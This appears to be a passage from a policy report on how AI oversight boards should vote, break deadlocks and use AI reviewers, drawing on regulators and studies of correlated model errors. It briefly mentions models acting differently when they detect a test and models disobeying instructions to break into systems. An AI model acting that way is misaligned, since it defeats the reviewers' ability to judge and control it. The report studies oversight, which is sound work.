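The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has five seats and reviews the rates that utilities and grid operators file with it. If it doesn't act within 60 days, the new rates take effect. In September 2014 a vacancy left it with four members, who couldn't agree on a filing by New England's grid operator. Akin Gump's *House Passes Fair Rates Act to Provide for Rehearing* reports that the rates took effect the day after the 60-day period ended.

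Connecticut and the consumer group Public Citizen went to court because they thought a supplier might have used its market power to raise those rates. The judges ruled that they couldn't review the tie because FERC hadn't made a decision. According to Steptoe's *DC Circuit Court Ties Its Hands in Case of FERC Deadlock*, the judges regretted this result because customers had to pay rates that courts couldn't review, even though no majority had approved them.

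Congress closed this gap in 2018. Courts can now review a tie as if it were an approval, and each commissioner has to put a written explanation on the record. The first such case concerned PJM, an eastern grid operator whose new auction rules took effect in 2021 after another tie. The court examined the commissioners' statements and upheld the result, according to Justia's *Electric Power Supply Associat v. FERC* (2024). Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) calls the approach reasonable but "a bit weird", because the half of the commission that favoured PJM in effect spoke for all of it.

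Unlike the FEC, FERC was still voting on orders in November 2026. But in June the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause, and Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency?* argues that the same reasoning probably covers FERC. If so, a president could turn a refusal into an approval by firing one commissioner. When three commissioners oppose a rate and two support it, firing one opponent creates a tie, and the rate takes effect.

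A tie can also remove conditions that one side wanted. In July 2026 the FTC had only two members when it reviewed the purchase of SkyWater, a chip manufacturer, by the quantum computing company IonQ. The chair wanted to approve the deal on conditions, such as a duty not to discriminate against SkyWater's other customers. The other commissioner saw too little evidence of harm to require any. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Two-Commissioner Deadlock's Impact On Antitrust Policy*, they split one to one and the companies closed the deal without conditions. IonQ therefore got better terms than it had already negotiated with the staff.

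### Six reviewers, three to three

Suppose Larkfield's board gains a sixth reviewer, Farah, an emergency doctor. Larkfield wants to release a new model, but a test of whether it helps amateurs with dangerous pathogens will take another 90 days. Amara, Chen and Emil vote to release the model now. Boris, Dalia and Farah vote to block the release until the test is finished. The charter requires four votes for any decision.

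A tied vote can be evidence that a model is unsafe. If the reviewers are as accurate and independent as those in section 4, they split three to three on 8.2% of unsafe models but only 1.5% of safe ones. If one model in ten is unsafe, a tie raises the chance that this one is unsafe from 10% to 38%. Releasing it would then be right only if approving an unsafe model were less than 1.6 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is hard to believe when the model might help someone spread a disease.

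#### A casting vote

If the chair can break ties, the board always reaches a decision, but the outcome here depends on who the chair is. Larkfield releases the model if Chen is chair but not if Dalia is, so it would care a great deal about who is appointed. A tie-breaking chair also makes the sixth reviewer redundant in theory. If all six reviewers are equally accurate and independent, the board approves exactly the same share of safe models, and of unsafe ones, as a board of five that decides by majority. FERC's chair controls the agenda but has no casting vote (Bracewell 2023).

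#### A deadline with a stated default

With a deadline, Larkfield knows when it will have an answer, but whichever side prefers the default has a reason to stop negotiating. If the default is release, Amara, Chen and Emil can wait, while Boris has to win over one of them before time runs out. FERC's requirement of written reasons would help because those three would have to defend the release publicly, but it wouldn't change the result.

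#### A lower threshold in a second round

Some bodies, such as the European Data Protection Board, accept a smaller majority if the first vote fails. Lowering the threshold can't fairly settle a three-to-three split, because if three votes are enough to approve the model, the other three should be enough to refuse it.

If the charter requires five votes and the board splits four to two, a second round that requires only four could resolve the deadlock. But reviewers who know that four votes will be enough in the second round have no reason to seek a fifth in the first. With reviewers like those in section 4, lowering the threshold from five votes to four raises the share of unsafe models approved about tenfold, from 0.16% to 1.7%, and the share of safe models approved from 89% to 98%. A second round is useful mainly when new evidence arrives between the votes.

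#### Referral to a higher authority

Larkfield's board could send the case to someone else. That worked in the Microsoft antitrust case, which the Justice Department brought after the FTC deadlocked two to two. The EU's appeal committee is a worse model, because sending the GM drafts back to the same countries added weeks and changed none of the ten results.

The higher authority therefore needs different people with no stake in the release. Larkfield's directors would be a poor choice because they want the sales. A government department would be better but might know less about the model than Boris does. Referral also makes it easier for reviewers to avoid a hard decision, as governments did over glyphosate.

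#### Temporary or partial approval

The board could let 50 vetted hospitals use the model until the test is finished. EU law allows similar temporary measures in urgent cases. Where a law provides for it, the Commission can adopt a measure immediately, normally for up to six months, but must submit it to a committee within 14 days. Under the examination procedure, the Commission must repeal the measure if the committee rejects it.

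Temporary approval works well here because the reviewers disagree about whether to wait for a test with a known end date. It is less suitable for disagreements about acceptable risk, which 90 days won't resolve. Farah may also find it harder to vote to withdraw the model once the hospitals have built their work around it.

#### Alternates

Alternates step in when a member is absent or a seat is empty. They can't break a tie, but they keep absences from determining the outcome. Without alternates, if Farah fell ill and the charter required only a majority of those present, the board would approve the model by three votes to two. If the charter kept the four-vote rule and two more members left, the board would be in much the same position as the FEC.

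Alternates cost money, and without regular access to confidential evidence they will vote on a model they barely understand. Who appoints them also matters. In 2026 Trump removed the last three members of another US body, the Election Assistance Commission, according to ProPublica's *Trump Pushes Out Remaining Members of Bipartisan Election Commission Ahead of Midterms*. Alternates offer little protection if the person who removes members also chooses their replacements. Larkfield's charter could name alternates when the board is formed and have them fill vacant seats automatically.

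### Who gains from delay

Suppose nobody breaks the tie and the six reviewers stay split until the test ends on day 90. Larkfield would earn $1 million a day from a full release and $100,000 a day from limited access.

| Default | Sales Larkfield loses in 90 days | Who has the model before the result | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $90 million | Only Larkfield's own staff | Boris, Dalia, Farah and Larkfield's competitors |
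| Release after 30 days | $30 million | The public, for 60 days | Larkfield, Amara, Chen and Emil |
| Limited access during review | $81 million | 50 hospitals, for 90 days | The hospitals and, to a lesser extent, Larkfield's competitors |

If the default is no release, Larkfield has a strong reason to finish the test early and offer concessions, but Boris, Dalia and Farah do not. They could ask for another test on day 90, and another after that, without losing anything. The board could limit this by fixing the pass mark in advance, as in section 5.

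A default of release after 30 days, the same period as the voluntary US review, reverses these incentives. Larkfield gains by answering questions slowly, because each day of delay brings the release closer. Starting the clock only once Larkfield has handed over all the evidence would prevent the crudest stalling, but the larger problem would remain, because the test takes three times as long as the deadline. If three reviewers could stop the clock until the result came in, they could block the release for as long as the test lasted, and the default would in practice be no release.

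Limited access gives both sides something to lose only if the limits are tight. If Larkfield could choose customers who bring in 90% of its sales, it would lose just $9 million in 90 days and have little reason to finish the test. If access were so narrow that Larkfield earned almost nothing, the decision would be close to a refusal. Limited access also needs an end date, or three reviewers could keep the model limited indefinitely. The 50 hospitals get a tool that others lack, so they may prefer a longer review.

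For this model, limited access is probably the best of the three, because the worry is that an amateur will get help with pathogens, and vetted hospitals are unlikely to give an amateur access. If the reviewers instead feared that the model might disobey its instructions and break into other systems, no release would be the safer default, because this could happen even if only one hospital had the model. Release after 30 days suits small changes to a model the board has already approved, where a mistake would do little harm and Larkfield could reverse it. It doesn't suit a model that Larkfield plans to publish for download, because a fourth vote to refuse on day 31 would come too late.

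## How far does the comparison with regulators hold?

Regulators of reactors, medicines, personal data and medical research have dealt for decades with disagreements like the one on Larkfield's board. An AI oversight body could copy most of their voting procedures, but it would be much harder to copy what those procedures rely on, such as legal powers to demand evidence and agreed ways to test it.

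### A reactor in Wyoming

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Its staff do the technical review, and up to five commissioners have then voted on whether to allow construction.

TerraPower applied in March 2024 for a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026), the staff started their formal review in May 2024 and issued their safety evaluation in December 2025. The commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, two years after TerraPower applied. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the application ran to 14,000 pages and the vote was unanimous. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*, the staff finished about eight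 months ahead of a 27-month schedule, and the commissioners' review, hearing and vote took another three months.

The permit lets TerraPower build the reactor but not run it. Once the plant is complete, the company has to submit a safety analysis of what it built and get a separate operating licence. The equivalent for Larkfield would be one permission to train a large model and another to deploy it, so reviewers could still refuse deployment after testing the finished model.

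People who might be affected by a reactor can ask for a hearing before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, whose judges work within the NRC. They can appeal the board's decision to the commissioners and then to a federal court. But the Supreme Court held in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that only the applicant and people the NRC had admitted to the proceeding could challenge a licence in court. In March 2026 the NRC proposed to speed up these contested hearings (Nuclear News, *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule*, 2026).

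Congress has required a hearing on reactor construction permits since 1957, when a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to hold this hearing after its staff had finished reviewing an application, to confirm that the review was adequate. The commissioners carried out this check for Kemmerer, and the NRC dropped it three months after that vote. Under the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the staff now run the hearing as a public meeting about 30 days after they accept an application. It is unclear whether commissioners will still vote on permits that nobody contests.

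The NRC argues that another formal check is unnecessary because its staff already consult the commissioners and a committee of reactor safety experts when they need to. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) notes that the old hearing excluded the public, who can now speak for up to five minutes each. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) that the new hearing produces no findings and binds nobody.

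The commissioners based their check largely on the staff's own work, so they would probably have repeated many of the staff's mistakes. Losing that check may therefore reduce safety less than the critics fear. But staff who expect five commissioners to question their report have a reason to write it more carefully.

### A drug for Alzheimer's disease

At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), outside experts vote on some drugs, but officials decide. Their best-known disagreement was over aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug.

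Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, Biogen found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. It completed its application in July 2020. That November, the FDA asked 11 outside experts whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

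The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, 11 months after the application. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Here the measure was the amount of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Officials hadn't asked the committee about accelerated approval, and had told it that they were not treating amyloid as evidence that the drug worked. Approving the drug this way therefore didn't formally contradict the committee's vote, which was on a different question.

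Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. In 2022, an inquiry by two House committees found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen, and that the two had written the experts' briefing document together. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 but cited business priorities, so its decision doesn't prove that the experts were right.

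Estimates of how often the FDA departs from its committees' advice depend on what one counts. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) studied 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied only drug committees, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA departed from about 12% of votes. It approved 97% of the drugs that committees favoured, but also about a third of those they opposed.

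The second study is more worrying for anyone who hopes an advisory board will restrain a developer. If Larkfield followed its reviewers' advice as often as the FDA did, it would release about one in three of the models they opposed. Zhang and her co-authors also found that the FDA departed more often from divided committees, so officials pay attention to the margin of a vote. Herding can distort that margin (see section 5).

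A company whose drug the FDA refuses to approve can appeal within the agency and then to a federal appeals court. People who think the FDA was wrong to approve a drug have a harder time challenging the decision. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed an abortion pill could not sue, because the FDA's decisions had not injured them. An AI law that copied this arrangement would let Larkfield challenge a false block but give almost nobody a way to challenge a false approval.

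### WhatsApp's larger fine

Under the European Union's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads most cross-border cases. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority doesn't accept their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the 27 national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor.

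The board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. If it fails, it has another two weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. The national authorities can't settle the disputed points in the meantime. The procedure therefore produces a decision as long as the members keep to the deadlines.

Ireland's authority began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018, and two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision to fine the company between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. Some objected, and Ireland referred the dispute to the board in June 2021. The board ruled on 28 July that Ireland had to find additional violations and impose a substantially higher fine, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*.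 The board left the amount to Ireland, which fined WhatsApp €225 million in August, at least four and a half times what it had planned.

A country that hosts a company's headquarters may be reluctant to punish it, because the company brings jobs and taxes. The other authorities don't share that interest, so a binding vote can correct for the host's reluctance. A similar problem could arise in AI if Larkfield applied for approval wherever it expected the most lenient reviewers.

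WhatsApp challenged Ireland's decision in the Irish courts and the board's ruling in the EU's General Court, as eucrim's *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* describes. The General Court dismissed the case in December 2022 because it considered the ruling only a step towards Ireland's decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, reversed this in February 2026. It held in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that the ruling had left Ireland no discretion, so WhatsApp could challenge it directly. The case went back to the General Court, and four and a half years after the fine, no EU court had yet ruled on whether the board was right.

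Larkfield could face the same problem if an expert board's vote bound a government department that then signed the order. A law that sets up such a board should state which of the two decisions a developer can challenge, and where.

The board doesn't appear to have used this procedure to settle a dispute about an AI system. Its December 2024 opinion on when developers may use personal data to train models, issued at Ireland's request, was general guidance. Italy's authority acted alone when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, because OpenAI had no European headquarters and so no lead authority.

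### One study and 43 ethics boards

In the United States, an ethics board must approve most government-funded research on people. A board has at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. A majority of members must attend, and a majority of those present decides. A university's managers can stop a study that the board has approved, but they can't allow one that it has refused. This rule would suit an AI company well because its executives could be more cautious than the reviewers but not less cautious.

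Studies at several sites used to need approval from a board at each site. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for a quick review, but only ten boards gave it one. Thirty-one insisted on a full review, one exempted it from review, and one refused it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days per site, with a median of 286. The researchers spent about 4,680 hours of staff time on approvals over 19 months. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12% asked for any change to the study's procedures or substance.

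Federal rules don't give researchers an outside appeal against a board, so they usually revise the study and resubmit it to the same people.

The US government has since moved towards a single board. The National Institutes of Health has required one for most of the multi-site studies it funds since January 2018, and a wider federal rule followed in January 2020. Some of the best evidence on the effect predates these rules. Todd Wagner and colleagues (2010) found that sites using a central board for cancer trials got approval about 34 days sooner and saved about six hours of staff time per study. At that scale, though, the board cost more to run than it saved. It is also hard to tell whether a single board protects people better or worse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the agencies overseeing these boards had not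 assessed how well they protect participants.

A single board makes results consistent, but each of its decisions affects every site. Suppose each board, like the reviewers in section 4, approves 90% of safe proposals and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 43 separate boards, about four would refuse a safe study and about nine would approve an unsafe one. A single board would approve an unsafe study one time in five, but the study would then run at all 43 sites. The average number of sites running an unsafe study is the same under both arrangements, about nine.

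The average differs for an AI model because one approval may be enough to deploy it everywhere. A developer could then keep applying until someone agreed, as with the private certifiers in section 4. GAO investigators demonstrated this risk in 2009. They invented a surgical gel and asked three commercial ethics boards to approve a plan to test it on people. Two refused, and the third approved the plan unanimously.

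### Where the time goes

| Case | Who reviewed it | Total time | Time for the group decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer reactor | NRC staff, then up to five commissioners | 24 months | Three months | Licensing board, commissioners, then federal court |
| Aducanumab | FDA staff and officials, with 11 outside experts | 11 months | One day for the experts' meeting | Within the FDA, then federal court |
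| WhatsApp fine | Ireland's authority, then the European board | 32 months | Under two months | Irish and EU courts |
| Study at 43 clinics | 43 boards, each with at least five members | 19 months | 19 months | No outside appeal under federal rules |

In the first three cases, gathering and checking evidence took most of the time. Larkfield would therefore save little time by removing a few reviewers from its board, but could save a lot by having Boris start his tests during training. The 43 clinics are the exception, because each board repeated the others' work.

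All four processes would still be too slow for AI. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in June 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about four months later, in October. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of a small reactor in Tennessee took 14 months, three times as long, according to the agency's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026).

A reactor also stays in use far longer than a model. TerraPower plans to seek a licence to operate for 40 years, so a two-year review is about 5% of that time. For a model that its developer replaces after four months, the same share is six days. The 30 days in the US executive order are a quarter of that model's life, which helps explain why developers resisted a longer period. But this argument matters less for a model that anyone can download, because it may do harm for years after its developer has replaced it.

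The FDA partly solves this problem by using different default outcomes at different stages. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects. To sell the drug, it has to wait for approval, even if the FDA misses its deadline. Larkfield's charter could likewise allow a trial with a few hundred users if the reviewers raise no objection within 30 days, but require a vote in favour before public release.

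### What AI oversight bodies lack

Regulators can demand evidence. The FDA inspects clinical trial sites and analyses data on individual patients. European data protection authorities can order a company to hand over information and can enter its premises. Most reviewers of AI models have to rely on a contract or goodwill. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can require documents and test a model itself (see section 3).

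Regulators also have more settled standards. Since 1962, a company has had to show the FDA "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that a drug works, and the two sides often agree beforehand on what a trial will measure. There is no equivalent standard for showing whether a model will stay within its permissions or help an amateur make a weapon. A developer and its reviewers can therefore disagree about whether a test is meaningful, as well as about its result.

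Settled standards don't end disagreements, as aducanumab showed, and they fit new technology badly. Kemmerer was the first power reactor to rely fully on a risk-based method that industry developed and the NRC endorsed in 2020, according to Power Magazine. NRC staff still had to grant four exemptions from existing rules. If an agency with 50 years of experience needs exemptions for a new kind of reactor, AI reviewers will probably need to revise their tests for almost every major model.

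A court can also overturn a regulator's decision. AI developers can't count on that in the United States, where the controls on Anthropic ended before a court had ruled on them (see section 3). They can challenge decisions made under the EU's AI Act in EU courts, although a case as slow as WhatsApp's would outlast several generations of models. A useful AI law would let a judge decide within days whether an order stays in force while the case continues. If a company's own committee refuses a release, there is usually no government decision for a court to review.

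### Regulators also depend on companies

One reply is that this comparison makes regulators look better than they are, because they depend on evidence from the firms they regulate. Biogen ran the aducanumab trials, and TerraPower wrote the 14,000 pages that the NRC reviewed. If the public accepts drugs and reactors on that basis, it seems unfair to reject an AI review because the developer ran most of the tests.

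The reply is right that reviewers don't need to produce all the evidence themselves. That would be very expensive, and nobody knows a model better than its developer. But a regulator can check the evidence it receives. FDA statisticians analysed Biogen's data and disagreed with the company about what it showed. They could do this because Biogen had to submit the underlying data, and because lying to the FDA is a crime. Larkfield's reviewers would need the full test results, including failed runs, and the ability to repeat some of the tests.

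An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Volkswagen programmed them to recognise an emissions test and pollute less until it was over, and regulators missed this for years. Independent researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI reviewers could similarly compare test results with records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, which gives them another reason to start with limited access.

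### Who can fire the commissioners

Congress could fill many of these gaps by creating an AI commission with legal powers, published standards and a route to court. But Congress could probably no longer protect the commissioners from the president.

In March 2025, President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) two Democratic members. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he didn't accuse them of any of these. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners in this way. The majority reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that voters know whom to blame.

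More than two dozen multi-member agencies have similar protections, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of such commissions at will. DLA Piper (2026) includes the NRC among these agencies. The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court refused 5–4 to let Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor while her case continued, because it thought the government was unlikely to win.

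An AI commission would almost certainly fall under the general rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that, in the court's view, an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private companies or decides cases against them. Blocking Larkfield's release would surely count. The ruling changes less for the FDA, which belongs to an ordinary government department and whose commissioner the president could already fire. It doesn't affect European data protection authorities, whose members can be dismissed under EU law only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job. It also doesn't let the president fire the members of a private body such as OpenAI's committee.

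The democratic case for the ruling is that a decision to release or stop a powerful AI system could affect everyone, and voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. But the ruling weakens the main reason for having several reviewers. If one person can fire all five commissioners for voting the wrong way, fear of dismissal can influence all their votes. Their mistakes would then be correlated even if each had studied different evidence.

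Congress can still set the commission's procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could require a quorum or a supermajority, though this would make an agency slower or unable to act. The effect would depend heavily on the exact rule. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, a release needs its approval, and two commissioners are opposed. If the law requires a majority of those present, the president can fire the two opponents and the other three can approve the model unanimously. If it requires four votes even when seats are empty, those three can't approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement. If models instead go ahead unless four commissioners vote to stop them, the president can guarantee a release by firing any two.

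## What changes when some of the reviewers are AI systems?

Suppose the tests of Larkfield's new model produce 200,000 transcripts. If Amara needs five minutes for each, reading them all will take her about eight years of full-time work. An AI system could read them overnight, so a body that wants all the evidence checked will probably have to use one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues add in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that as models become more capable, people find it harder to spot their mistakes and may rely more on other models to do it.

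None of the published rules described in sections 2 and 3 gives an AI system a vote on a deployment. But several of those bodies publish little about how they decide, so an AI system's judgement may or may not be binding in practice. An AI system can have a lot of influence even without a vote. If it picks 500 transcripts for Amara to read, it also determines which ones she never sees. AI systems already act alone on much smaller matters. For example, the filter that Anthropic trained in June 2026 blocks a user's request without any person's approval.

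### Copies of one model

Suppose Larkfield adds four copies of one AI model to the original board of five, and a majority of the nine decides. Each copy is as accurate as the human reviewers in section 4, but the copies always vote the same way. If they approve, one human approval is enough for release, and if they refuse, all five people must approve. The board now approves 13.5% of unsafe models, up from 5.8% without the copies, and blocks 4.1% of safe ones, up from 0.9%.

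Copies of the same model can differ a little because a model's answers usually involve some randomness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated quantities, the errors of two answers from the same model still had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

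Researchers often convert such correlations into a number of "effective votes", meaning how many independent votes would carry the same information. For $n$ reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Thirty answers from one of those small models are worth about 1.1 votes. More answers would barely help, because their combined worth can never exceed $1/\rho$ votes.

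### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies should be more useful as reviewers than copies of one model, but they also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, it looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most right answers anyway. On the first leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

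Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A body that picks AI reviewers by company could therefore unknowingly choose two that make nearly the same errors.

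Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The cause of this trend is unclear, though harder questions didn't seem to explain much of it.

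Several papers from 2026 measured how AI models perform when they vote as a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%, and removing one of the models raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

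*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels on product data, reports a similar loss of independence with 21 combinations of model and prompt.

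| Panel | Votes cast | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, asked repeatedly (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

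Effective votes measure information, so a panel can have more of them and still be less accurate. The ten votes in the bottom row came from models that were right only about 63% of the time, so Larkfield would still do better with the three leading models. Hossain and colleagues also tried a mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones, which had 3.8 effective votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about which responses were safer, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%, but both figures are low for a body that reviews safety.

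A panel can outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did, but a body can't assume that its own panel will. It should treat a unanimous vote by AI reviewers with even more suspicion than section 4 recommended for human reviewers.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on these tasks would provide four to six effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate may be too high, because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and takes their majority as the right answer. All these experiments used short questions with known answers, so the correlations may be different when reviewers judge a whole deployment.

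### What may an AI reviewer overrule?

An AI reviewer with a vote needs a rule for when its judgement takes effect. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared two such rules while keeping the reviewer's output the same. One AI model proposed a decision, and a second reviewed it.

Ali ran two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, on 96 invented tasks in each of two domains. In the first, each task listed seven policies and what seven people wanted. The chosen policy had to be within a set distance of one protected person's wishes, and the correct choice was the permitted policy closest to everyone's wishes overall. In the second, each task listed seven sets of public projects. The chosen set had to fit a budget and reach enough of a protected group, and the correct choice was the permitted set with the greatest total benefit.

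For every task, the reviewer saw three proposals on separate occasions. One was correct, one broke the binding rule, and one obeyed the rule but wasn't the best option. Ali then applied two different rules to the same written review:

- **Broad authority.** Whatever the reviewer recommends becomes the decision, provided the software can read the answer. The reviewer may recommend keeping the proposal.
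- **Evidence gate.** The reviewer's replacement takes effect only if its record correctly shows that the proposal broke the binding rule and that the replacement obeys it. A program checks the record against the task's data.

With broad authority, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals in the first domain with worse ones, though nearly all of Mistral's replacements still obeyed the binding rule. The evidence gate necessarily made none worse, because a correct proposal breaks no rule. The table shows the gate's effect, in percentage points, on the share of decisions that ended on the best option.

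| Original proposal | First domain, Qwen | First domain, Mistral | Second domain, Qwen | Second domain, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +88.5 | +88.5 | +59.4 | +40.6 |
| Broke the rule | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Obeyed the rule but wasn't best | −2.1 | −6.3 | −51.0 | −87.5 |

The bottom row shows the gate's drawback. In the second domain, both reviewers were good at improving permitted but mediocre proposals, and the gate stopped them from doing so. Which rule is better therefore depends on the mix of proposals. If all proposals are permitted, the gate is better in the second domain only when more than 46% of them are already correct if Qwen is the reviewer, or more than 68% if Mistral is. In the first domain, those thresholds are 2.3% and 6.6%.

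The reviewers may have spoiled proposals because the form always asked for a recommendation. Ali therefore gave them an explicit choice to keep, replace or escalate, on 48 tasks from the first domain. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept all 48 mediocre ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced and spoiled every correct proposal. Neither model escalated. The new form made Qwen cautious but did not restrain Mistral, so an oversight body would have to test each model with the exact form it plans to use.

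The experiment's 85 spoiled proposals are weak evidence of how often a leading model would spoil a real safety plan. Both models are small, the tasks are synthetic, and a program could always work out the right answer. Ali used only one reviewer at a time, and in the tests where the models wrote the proposals, each model reviewed its own.

The distinction between a reviewer's skill and its power is still useful. Larkfield's charter could let an AI reviewer stop a release only by showing that a test result missed a threshold fixed in advance, with a record that anyone on the board can check. Its other objections would be advice to the human reviewers. This would limit the damage a bad AI reviewer could do, but it would leave the human reviewers to catch any danger that the thresholds don't cover.

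### Who could have stopped it?

When several AI agents share a decision, harm can occur that none of them could have prevented alone. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study how to arrange control to avoid this. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent could have guaranteed that no harm would follow, whatever the others did. An arrangement has *peer k-oversight* if every harmful outcome has at least $k$ responsible agents.

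In the paper's main example, six factories share three lakes and take turns dumping waste, each into one of the two lakes it can reach. Each lake is within reach of four factories, and its fish die only if all four use it. If one AI agent controls every factory, only that agent can be responsible. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either agent can keep all the fish alive on its own by spreading its waste evenly. Both agents are therefore responsible if any fish die, so the arrangement has two-oversight.

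Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some way of dividing control achieves $k$-oversight, then a division among just $k$ agents does too. They also prove that a computer can find such a division, or show that none exists, in a time that grows manageably with the size of the process.

The definition is hard to meet when reviewers vote. Suppose Amara, Boris and Chen vote in turn on an unsafe model. If each can veto the release, any of them could have prevented it, so the arrangement has three-oversight. Under majority rule, the model is released if Amara and Boris approve it, whatever Chen does. Nobody is then responsible under this definition, because the other two could have outvoted Amara, and a refusal from Boris would only have left the decision to Chen. Mohsen and Naumov point out the same gap in a simultaneous majority vote.

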